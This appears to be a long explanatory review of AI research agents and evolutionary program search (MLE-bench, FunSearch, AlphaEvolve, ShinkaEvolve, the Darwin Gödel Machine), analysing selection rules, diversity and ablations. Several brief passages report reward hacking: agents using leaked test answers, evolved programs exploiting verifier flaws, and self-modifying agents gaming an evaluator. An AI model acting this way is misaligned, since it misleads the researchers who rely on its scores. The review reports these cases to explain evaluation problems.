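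*FML-bench* (2026) tests six research agents, including both versions of The AI Scientist, on 18 machine-learning research tasks. A simple greedy agent came close to the best tree-search agent, and both were well ahead of the other four. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks with many available improvements, and tree or evolutionary search on tasks where improvements were rare. This fits the stepping-stone argument, because an agent that can easily improve its best solution does not need to return to a worse one. An agent that explored more broadly only when its progress stalled did better than all six, although its designers built it after seeing this pattern.

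### Choosing solutions by a noisy score

An agent on MLE-bench cannot see the test answers, so it has to estimate how good each solution is. Toledo and colleagues' agents used five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the training data into five parts, trained on four and scored the model on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for scoring. They used the average score to choose which solution to build on and which one to submit.

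These estimates are noisy, so a search that generates many solutions will tend to pick one whose score was lucky. Toledo and colleagues found that choosing each run's final solution by its test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, depending on the search policy. This is more than the combined gain of eight points from the new operators and search policy.

An agent couldn't recover all of those points in practice, because choosing by test score also rewards luck on the test data. Still, the agents often found better solutions than the ones they submitted. A larger archive could make this worse by giving an agent more chances to pick a solution with a lucky score. According to Meta's summary of *AIRA₂*, overfitting of this kind can make performance decline as a search runs longer.

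*AIRA₂* uses one set of data to guide the search, including the selection of parents, and another to choose the final solution. This makes a solution that scored well by luck during the search less likely to be chosen. The evaluation runs in a separate container, and the agent sees only the resulting score.

### Whether diverse ideas cause better results

If archives help by keeping a search varied, agents with more varied ideas should do better. Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested this on a very large scale, with 11,000 runs on MLE-bench that used six language models and took 264,000 GPU hours. They looked at the first ideas an agent drafted for each task, at most five, and recorded which type of machine-learning model each one proposed to train. They then calculated the entropy of these choices,

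H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of ideas that used type i. An agent that always proposes the same type scores 0, and one that divides its ideas equally among four types scores 2.

Diversity and medal rate had a correlation of 0.57, but the agents fell into two clusters. OpenAI's o3 and its two open-weight models were high on both measures, while Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM were lower on both. A more capable model may propose more varied ideas and also write better code, which would produce the correlation even if diversity had no effect on medal rate.

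Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore tested the effect of reducing diversity on MLE-bench lite. To encourage variety, their normal setup showed agents the other drafts for the same task, asked for different levels of complexity, and told them to vary their approach. The low-diversity version still showed agents earlier drafts but asked for similar ideas, and it dropped the instructions to vary complexity and approach. The share of tasks on which an agent tried no more than two types of model rose from 40 to 70 percent, and medal rates fell by 6.9 points for greedy search and 8.4 for tree search.

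They attribute the drop in medals to agents with less varied ideas getting stuck on ones they could not carry out. In two competitions on converting written text to its spoken form, the low-diversity agents repeatedly tried to use the language model T5 and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other methods that worked. These two competitions account for about half of the drop. The rest is fairly small and spread over 20 competitions.

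A further experiment in the same paper complicates the causal claim. To study temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed all three features from the greedy agent without asking for similar ideas. Its medal rate barely changed:

| Prompting | Greedy search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with all three features | 45.5% | 47.0% |
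| Request for similar ideas | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| No features and no request for similar ideas, usual temperature | 45% | not tested |

Across temperatures from 0.05 to 2, the medal rate stayed between 44 and 46 percent. Telling an agent to repeat itself clearly hurts performance, but the features that encourage variety seem to add little to what the model does anyway. The result also casts some doubt on the explanation for why AIRA's operators are better, because two of the removed features, the view of sibling drafts and the complexity request, were among the main changes from AIDE, and the agent did just as well without them. The longer reasoning or the better debugging memory may have mattered more.

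Results on other tasks are mixed. The original *FML-bench* (2025), which had eight research problems, found that agents with more varied exploration improved more. The 2026 version, which has 18 tasks, found no significant association between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance. Agents did better when they converged early and focused on one direction. I think these studies suggest that some variety at the start protects against failure, but continued variety has no consistent benefit.

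### How often models repeat ideas

Language models repeat themselves even when they can see their earlier ideas. Lu and colleagues found that The AI Scientist often produced very similar ideas in different runs and even with different models. Two of the four diffusion papers they highlighted split the same part of an image-generating model into two branches, though each developed the idea differently.

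The literature check didn't reliably catch ideas that lacked novelty, partly because each model judged its own ideas. GPT-4o rated all 51 of its ideas as novel on one topic and 41 of 51 on another. Such a check also doesn't stop a system from proposing the same unpublished idea in every run, because it compares ideas only with published papers.

How much a language model repeats itself depends on the scaffold as well as on the model. Audran-Reiss and colleagues compared AIDE with the greedy AIRA agent, using o3 in both. Two types of model, gradient-boosted decision trees and convolutional networks, made up 70 percent of AIDE's first drafts. The four most common types made up about the same share of the AIRA agent's. Two specific models accounted for 43 percent of AIDE's drafts, while the nine most common accounted for that share of the AIRA agent's.

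Newer models have not removed the problem. Chen, Tong and colleagues report in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that stronger, highly aligned models add less and less diversity as they generate more ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares several systems for generating research ideas and finds that The AI Scientist with GPT-5.4 produced the least original ideas, although the idea stages of such end-to-end systems also produced the most feasible ones. Ideas that resemble existing work are easier to carry out, so filtering for feasibility may also remove original ideas.

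*Ground, Iterate, Trace* proposes CAR as a successor for this stage. CAR represents concepts from earlier papers and their relations as a graph, which an agent edits over several rounds to develop a proposal. CAR's methods were more novel than those of The AI Scientist. Compared with those of another idea-generating agent, they were more feasible but not significantly more novel. *IDEAgent* (2026) takes an approach closer to MAP-Elites and searches for ideas that are good and different from each other.

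### MLE-bench results in 2026

Medal rates on MLE-bench have risen quickly. In the original paper, the best setup, AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9 percent of the 75 competitions. The AIRA agent reached 31.6 percent with o3 in 2025. By April 2026, the highest score on the official leaderboard was 77.8 percent, achieved by Disarray, a system that combines four models.

Disarray's score comes with a warning that the agent used leaked test answers. The best score without that warning was 61.3 percent, reached by both MLEvolve and PiEvolve, which mainly use Gemini 3 Pro. Several competitions reveal answers in their public files. In one about requests for free pizza, a data field shows which requests succeeded. That competition is also in the lite version that Toledo and colleagues used. The benchmark's maintainers plan to fix these problems in a second version. For now, the warnings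 depend on developers reporting that their agents used a leak.

Medal rates can also exaggerate small differences. Audran-Reiss and colleagues report that in about half of the lite competitions, the best human score is less than 3 percent better than the bronze threshold. Medals are also easier to win in older competitions. Most of the agents in their study won no medals in most competitions held after 2022.

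Better models explain only part of the rise. *MARS* (2026) reports that AIDE with Gemini 3 Pro won medals in 17.8 percent of attempts on the benchmark's hardest group of competitions, compared with 11.7 percent for o1-preview on the leaderboard. MLEvolve, also with Gemini 3 Pro, reached 42.2 percent on the same group. The set-ups differed in other ways, but the scaffold clearly matters a great deal. Much of its contribution may be basic reliability, since AIDE with Gemini 3 Pro made a valid submission in only 55.6 percent of attempts.

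## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: archives of programs

Research agents on MLE-bench have to choose between solutions using noisy scores. But for many problems in mathematics and engineering, a short program can check and score a candidate, often exactly, so a search can test thousands of candidates with little risk of picking one that was merely lucky. Google DeepMind built FunSearch and later AlphaEvolve for such problems. In both systems, the archive is a database of programs.

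### FunSearch's islands and resets

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies FunSearch to several problems, including the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from an n-dimensional grid with three positions along each axis so that no three chosen points lie on a line. Each program builds a set by adding points one at a time, always taking the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch changes only the function that assigns priorities, and people wrote the rest of the program. The evaluator runs each program and scores it by the number of points in its set. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run for too long or produce an invalid set, and stores all the others regardless of score.

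The database divides the programs among several islands, which are separate populations that all start from the same program. To create a new program, FunSearch does the following:

1. It picks an island at random, with equal chances for all.
2. It draws two programs from that island. For each, it picks a cluster of programs that have identical scores on every test input, and then a program from the cluster, favouring short ones.
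3. It shows the language model both programs, the lower scorer first, and asks for the next version.
4. It scores the child and stores it on the same island.

A cluster with score sᵢ has probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T), with T = T₀ · (1 − (n mod N)/N),

where n is the number of programs on the island, and T₀ and N are constants. The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If one cluster scores a point more than another, it is 2.7 times as likely to be picked when T is 1 and about 22,000 times as likely when T is 0.1. As an island fills up, T falls from T₀ towards zero and then jumps back, so the search on each island alternates between broad exploration and nearly greedy search.

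Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program and deletes all programs on the worse half. It restarts each of these islands with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen survivor. A weak program can therefore survive as long as its island ranks in the better half, but if the island falls behind, any stepping stones on it are lost. After a few resets, most islands probably descend from the same few programs.

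In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only 4 of 140 runs found it. At that rate, there is about a 75 percent chance that none of ten runs would find it, so an experiment with a few runs per method could easily fail to detect a real difference between two searches. FunSearch also evolved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. With 100,000 items, this rule used 0.03 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the common "best fit" rule used 3.79 percent more.

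### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

FunSearch changed single functions of up to 20 lines and needed around a million samples from its language model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that edits files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that trains an image classifier:

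1. **Selection:** The database supplies a parent with an average score of 0.624 over two measures. It also supplies an earlier program that scored 0.513, as inspiration.
2. **Prompt:** The prompt contains both programs with their scores and asks for a new idea to improve the parent.
3. **Edit:** The model proposes a larger network, with six processing blocks instead of three, and a training method that penalises large weights. It writes each change as a piece of old code and its replacement, and AlphaEvolve swaps them to produce the child.
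4. **Evaluation:** The evaluator trains the new classifier and measures its performance. Users can also set up a cascade, in which a child has to do well on easy tests before AlphaEvolve spends compute on harder ones.
5. **Storage:** If the child is promising, it joins the database with its scores and may become a parent or an inspiration later.

Novikov and colleagues say only that a combination of MAP-Elites and islands inspired the database's algorithm. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the features that keep the programs diverse. With those features, the larger classifier could survive with a lower score than its parent because the two could occupy different cells.

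### Results in mathematics and at Google

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this kind, which follows from Strassen's 1969 algorithm, needs 49. AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimisation program and improved it through 15 successive changes. The evolved programs beat the previous records for 14 matrix sizes.

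Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. Many of the improvements are small. For example, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres that touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record for this "kissing number".

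On many of these problems, the database stored search programs instead of solutions. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. The archive kept a variety of search programs, but the search over constructions was greedy because only the best one was passed from program to program.

Google deployed several of AlphaEvolve's results in its computing infrastructure. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on workloads the search had not used, and measurements after deployment agreed with their simulations. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini by 23 percent on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's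 edits, so the system slightly sped up the training of the models it depends on.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a routine at the core of many language models, by 32 percent, and simplified an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips. Tools used later in the chip design process independently found the same simplification.

### What the ablations test

To test the value of evolution, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same initial program every time instead of programs from the database. Over three runs with the same compute budget, this version did worse on average on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers.

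The comparison shows that building on earlier programs helps. It doesn't show that keeping inferior ones helps, because greedy search and latest-only search also build on earlier programs, and the ablations include neither. Using only a small language model or removing background information from the prompt also worsened results on matrix multiplication.

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, come closer to testing the archive itself. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system from Sakana AI that aims to need fewer evaluations. It keeps a fixed-size archive divided into islands and chooses parents with a rule inspired by the Darwin Gödel Machine. Within an island, the probability of picking program i is proportional to

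wᵢ = σ(λ(Fᵢ − F_med)) · 1/(1 + Nᵢ),

where Fᵢ is its score, F_med the median score, Nᵢ the number of children it already has, and λ a constant. The function σ converts the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that number is 0.95 for the best program, which already has four children. Its weight is 0.95/5 = 0.19. A program with the median score and no children has a weight of 0.5, so the search is more than twice as likely to pick it.

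Lange and colleagues compared this weighted rule with greedy search and with always starting from the initial program. The task was to place 26 circles in a square without overlap and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Greedy search improved quickly at first and then stalled, while the weighted rule kept improving and ended with a larger sum. Always starting from the initial program did worst.

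This is direct evidence for branching from programs other than the best, but it conflicts with the larger study by Gupta and colleagues, in which choosing among the top K programs gave no significant gain. One possible reason is that ShinkaEvolve's rule switches parents after several attempts, while sampling from the top K does not. The difference could also be due to chance, since results on circle packing vary a lot between runs.

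ShinkaEvolve also rejects children that are too similar to stored programs. It converts each program's code to a vector and compares the child's vector with the others on the island. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the child is meaningfully different. The similarity check improved results substantially, and the language model's judgement added little. This filter avoids evaluating near-copies. Greedy search could use it too, so its benefit isn't evidence for keeping inferior programs.

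The full ShinkaEvolve system beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing result after testing only 150 programs. In a separate 30-step search, it found a new term for the training objective of mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. The term also helped a model about five times as large as the one used in the search.

### Simple methods with the same budget

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal tested ShinkaEvolve against their two simple methods, sampling programs independently and working in rounds. They gave each method $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, and all three used Gemini 2.5 models. These are five of the results:

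| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Programs in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
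| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Across the nine problems, working in rounds beat ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling beat it on two, tied on two and lost on five. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the results don't establish which method is best, but they show that any advantage from islands and weighted selection is too small to stand out at this budget.

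The kissing number is an exception, since all three methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and its search programs could start from the best construction so far, which may have helped.

The simple methods also did well on other tasks. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10 competitive programming problems when each method generated 50 programs. The method that works in rounds beat AIDE, the tree-based research agent, on 6 of 10 machine-learning competitions.

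Gideoni and colleagues also tested methods, including Meta Agent Search and ShinkaEvolve, that search for agent scaffolds to answer competition maths questions. The chosen scaffolds lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between selection and the held-out test. A majority vote over several answers lost only about 5 points and beat them all on the test. Each search had scored its scaffolds on just 30 questions, three times each, so it tended to choose scaffolds that had scored well by chance. When Gideoni and colleagues re-evaluated the best fifth of the independently sampled scaffolds more thoroughly, they found one that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

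### Budget, formulation and model

A search can appear better because it has a larger budget. For $20, independent sampling produced 2,000 programs and ShinkaEvolve produced 500 to 800. This difference explains little of the simple methods' performance, which was only slightly worse when Gideoni and colleagues measured the budget in programs instead of dollars. But neither measure includes the compute that the programs use. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single program, and when that program is itself a search, much of the optimisation happens inside it.

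The problem's formulation can matter more than the search. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods reached the same value. All of them searched over functions built from four terms. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With this change, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the one from search alone.

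In a similar case, FunSearch raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the program it had found and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The search helped by producing readable code, but more than four fifths of the total gain came after the researchers added this restriction.

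Expert advice in the prompt has a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with its standard prompt, which includes hints about good arrangements, but in only one of three runs without the hints. The same hints made both simple methods worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote them to correct its own mistakes.

AlphaEvolve's users also put a lot of work into the set-up. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Users also have to close loopholes, because programs in some runs exploited flaws in their verifiers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a larger set of experiments, on 67 problems. As Gideoni and colleagues note, it found that a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem could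 decide whether the search improved a bound or got stuck.

The effect of the language model's strength is harder to separate from that of the other components. AlphaEvolve needed far fewer samples than FunSearch, but it had better models, richer prompts and a different database. Newer models also complicate the comparison between AlphaEvolve and the simple methods. Working in rounds matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems, but it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while AlphaEvolve had used Gemini 2.0. A better model may now need little help to do some of what AlphaEvolve's search contributed in early 2025.

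### What changes during a run

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined every edit in 121 runs, because final scores don't show how a search reached its result. The 100-step runs used four open-source systems (including ShinkaEvolve) and five language models on six mathematical problems and ten competitive programming problems.

A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 200. The most common type was tuning numerical constants. Edits that brought in an external software library, made the code more efficient, or changed the program's structure were rarer but most likely to raise a score. For external libraries, the odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high as for other edits. This figure is the least reliable, because it rests on 104 edits and this was the only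 type on which the model and the annotators agreed poorly.

The searches also restored code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30 percent of added lines were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five steps earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. Some of these may be trivial lines that many programs contain, but the pattern suggests that storing old programs does not stop a model from undoing and redoing the same changes. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model which lines its parent's lineage has already deleted.

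The final best program was typically four edits from the starting program in competitive programming and six in mathematics. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of the budget went to branches that did not lead to the best program. I don't think this counts against archives, since even if a search picked every parent uniformly from all earlier programs, its 75th program would be about five edits from the start. The small number of edits does suggest that runs of this length rarely build long chains of stepping stones. AlphaEvolve's 15 changes to its matrix program came from a much larger search.

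Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the progress came from tuning constants. They took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs, kept their structure, and adjusted only the constants with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next values to try. With 24 evaluations per program, this improved 22 of 36 programs. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score. In one run on placing points to avoid small triangles, the full search reached 0.521 and the tuned mid-run program reached 0.886.

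The test shows that a standard method that takes little compute could have replaced many of the later steps, though the search still had to find those mid-run programs first. A further experiment suggests that improvements depend heavily on the prompt, which includes the programs drawn from the archive. When Pelleriti and colleagues reran the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs ten times each, the model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new ones typically reached about 76 percent of the original score.

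### Use in late 2026

Google now uses AlphaEvolve routinely in its engineering work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, describes regular use in designing the company's next AI chips. The system also helped find better rules for deciding what to keep in a memory cache in two days, a task that had previously taken months. In Google's Spanner database, it cut the ratio of data written to storage to data users asked to save by 20 percent.

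Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains that customers supply a starting program and an evaluator, which runs on their own machines. AlphaEvolve sends them candidate programs and receives only the scores. The payments company Klarna tested nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its training pipelines. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. These accounts come from the seller and its customers, and compare the results with existing software, not with simpler search methods.

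Sakana AI counts ShinkaEvolve among the foundations of its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which aims to build AI systems that improve themselves with modest compute. The company reports that its systems have produced changes that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment.

Google DeepMind's newer work combines search with other methods. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how teams of agents and formal verification can improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Formal verification can prove that a program meets its specification for every input, while an evaluator that runs tests checks only a limited set of inputs.

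## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of coding agents that rewrite themselves

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive can edit their own code. Each is built to fix problems in software projects, and an agent is itself a software project. Meta Agent Search needed a separate designer to do the editing, and the programs in AlphaEvolve's database do not edit code. Zhang and colleagues, who presented the system at ICLR 2026, expected progress to compound, because an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at producing its successor.

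The design assumes both that self-editing helps and that branching from agents other than the best one helps. The experiments include controls for both assumptions, but the main control for the archive removes more than the archive.

### The starting agent and its tasks

The archive starts with one deliberately simple agent, which runs on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its editing tool can only show a whole file or overwrite it, so the agent has to rewrite the entire file to change one line.

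Zhang and colleagues ran separate searches on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a Python project and a description of a real problem from GitHub, and hidden tests determine whether the agent's changes solve the problem. People have checked that the tasks are solvable. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages, and most solutions fit in a single file. In the Polyglot search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still edited the agents, but the agents used the cheaper o3-mini to solve the exercises.

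### One iteration

1. **Selection:** The search program draws a parent from the archive. Two attempts run in parallel on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot.
2. **Diagnosis:** The program normally picks a task that the parent failed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of its attempt, its proposed solution, and the hidden tests with their results. The prompt asks o1 for one improvement that would help with coding in general, written as a feature request.
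3. **Self-modification:** The parent receives this request as an ordinary coding task, with its own code as the project. Its changes produce the child.
4. **Testing:** On SWE-bench, the child first attempts 10 tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a further 140, for a total of 200.
5. **Storage:** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. The program discards all other children.

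Each search made 80 such attempts. Some attempts on SWE-bench started from a goal the system's designers wrote, such as preventing the agent from finishing without any changes, rather than from a failed task (He, 2026, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*).

The agents can rewrite their own tools, prompts and workflow, but they can't change how the search picks parents, what it stores or how it tests. The diagnosis step is also fixed. Because o1 chooses what to improve, an agent that got better at spotting its own weaknesses would gain nothing from it during the search. Only its skill at carrying out changes can compound. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no fundamental reason why agents couldn't diagnose themselves.

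Because o1 is shown the hidden tests, answers to particular tasks could end up in an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the changes by hand and found no sign of this, although some agents gamed a different evaluator in a separate experiment on made-up tool use.

Testing in stages keeps the cost down. Running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so running all 80 children on 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000. The actual SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

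The drawback is that many scores are imprecise. If an agent solves 40 percent of 60 tasks, the standard error is about six percentage points, so a child can easily score above or below its parent by chance. The early tasks are also narrow. The first 10 come from Django, a web framework, and the next 50 come from Django and Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation.

### What an edit looks like

One change that contributed to the best SWE-bench agent makes the agent retry when an attempt ends without a usable solution. If the agent has changed nothing, or only test files, the new code restores the project to its original state and starts again, for up to three attempts in total. Each retry's prompt includes a note explaining why the earlier attempts failed. The agent also wrote tests for this check.

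Another change let the agent replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file.

These are general improvements, as the diagnosis prompt requires, but the first one also depends on how the projects used in the search organise their tests. The check recognises test files partly by whether they are in a top-level folder called "tests". Django and Sphinx keep their tests there, but Astropy, an astronomy library that supplies some of the last 140 tasks, keeps them in folders throughout the project. The check would therefore accept a solution that changed only Astropy's tests.

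### How the search picks a parent

The search gives each agent a weight and draws parents in proportion to these weights. For an agent with score αᵢ, between 0 and 1, and nᵢ working children, the weight is

wᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + nᵢ).

The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents that the search has not yet built on much. With three agents in the archive, the calculation looks like this:

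| Agent | Score | Working children | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 14% |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 73% |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 13% |

Greedy search would pick A every time. Here the search is about five times as likely to pick B as A, and C has nearly the same chance as A even though C solves less than half as many tasks.

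The rule makes it easy for the search to continue from a child that scores lower than its parent. Suppose an agent scores 0.40 and has just produced its first working child. If that child scores about 0.31, nine points lower, it has the same weight as its parent.

The same tolerance is a drawback when the archive fills up with weak agents. If it holds one agent that scores 0.4 and thirty that score 0.2, all without children, the best agent is selected in only about one draw in six. A weak agent's selection weight falls as it produces working children, but each of those children becomes another candidate.

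Failed children don't count towards nᵢ, so an agent whose changes always break its code keeps its full weight, and the search may keep trying to modify it. This could be reasonable if the failures are bad luck, but the rule can't distinguish bad luck from an agent that is hard to modify.

### Results on the two benchmarks

On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0 percent of the tasks and the best agent in the archive solved 50.0 percent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues then ran the full Polyglot benchmark, on which the starting agent scored 14.2 percent and the best agent scored 30.7 percent.

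The full Polyglot result is the better measure of progress because it includes tasks that played no part in the search. If each agent repeated its earlier score on the 50 search tasks, which was 19 solved for the best agent, then the best agent solved about 29 percent of the other 175 tasks in the 225-task benchmark and the starting agent solved about 14 percent. The success rate on new tasks therefore roughly doubled, which is a large gain but much smaller than the one on the search tasks.

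Zhang and colleagues didn't report a similar check for SWE-bench. The 50.0 percent figure comes from 200 tasks that the search itself used, about three quarters of them from Django. It is likely an overestimate too, though probably not by enough to account for a gain of 30 points.

The Polyglot search was cheap enough to repeat. Over three runs, the best agents averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the main result wasn't a lucky run. The SWE-bench search wasn't repeated because each run costs far more.

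The search brought a very basic agent up to roughly the level that human designers had reached. In April 2025, OpenHands was the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. It solved 51.0 percent of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model. The best Polyglot agent clearly beat Aider, a popular coding agent that people had tested against that benchmark for over a year. Many of the gains came from rediscovering features that hand-built agents already had, such as viewing part of a file and replacing a piece of text.

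The scores are now dated. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, lists several systems above 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. A simple starting agent has less room for this kind of improvement when it runs on a stronger model.

### The two dips

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. They appeared at iterations 4 and 56 and may have served as stepping stones. Greedy search would not have branched from either of them.

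The archive may also help the search recover from a mediocre implementation of a useful feature. Zhang and colleagues found that agents in different branches implemented the same feature, such as finer-grained editing, in different ways and with very different results. If the first version lowers the score, greedy search goes back to the best agent and can try again. But if a mediocre version raises the score a little, greedy search keeps it and has to build on it. An archive search can return to an agent from before the change and implement the feature better.

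### Transfer to other models and languages

An agent's scaffold might help only the model that it was developed with. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model in the starting agent and in the best agent and ran both again:

| Benchmark | Model used in the search | Model used in the test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
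| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot (full) | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot (full) | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent improved on SWE-bench transferred well to a newer model. Its score rose by almost ten points when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude model, while the starting agent's score did not improve. The starting agent's simple scaffold seems to have prevented the newer model from using its abilities, perhaps because of the crude editing tool.

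Zhang and colleagues conclude from all four comparisons that the improvements generalise across models. The Polyglot results only weakly support this. The changes more than doubled the score with o3-mini, but the gains with the Claude models, which were already much better at these exercises, amount to about three tasks out of 225. The changes may mostly have fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

Transfer between programming languages worked better. In another experiment, the search used only the Python exercises from Polyglot. The resulting agent did about as well on other languages as the agent from the normal search, and much better than the starting agent or Aider.

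### What the controls isolate

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three altered versions:

| Version | Who edits | Which agent it modifies | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The parent itself | Any stored agent, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The parent itself | The best scorer so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | The starting agent | Any stored agent, by weight | 39.0% | 28.0% |
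| Latest-only | The parent itself | The newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

To test the archive, Zhang and colleagues mainly compare the full DGM with the latest-only version, "DGM w/o open-ended exploration". The latest-only version scored barely higher than the starting agent on SWE-bench and no higher on Polyglot. The full DGM beat it by 27 points on SWE-bench and 24 on Polyglot, which makes the archive seem indispensable.

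Latest-only search is a weak control, however, because it lacks selection by score as well as an archive. As He points out, nothing in this version favours good changes over bad ones. Its failure shows that unselected changes produce little improvement, but it doesn't show that branching from weaker agents helps.

Greedy search is the fairer test because it selects by score and differs from the full system only in how it picks the parent. Adding selection by score closes more than 60 percent of the gap between latest-only search and the full system on both benchmarks. Branching more widely may account for the remaining 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

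The SWE-bench difference is hard to interpret. One agent tested on 200 tasks can't score 39.7 percent, the greedy figure, because 79 successes would give 39.5 percent and 80 would give 40.0. The figure may come from a smaller set of tasks. For example, 23 successes out of 58 would give 39.7 percent. In that case the standard error of the difference would be about seven points, not counting variation between runs.

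The Polyglot evidence is somewhat stronger. Greedy search scored 30.0 percent, well below the full system's average of 40.7 percent over three runs. But Zhang and colleagues report only one greedy score, and greedy runs may vary more than archive runs because each depends on a single lineage. Several greedy runs on Polyglot would have settled this inexpensively.

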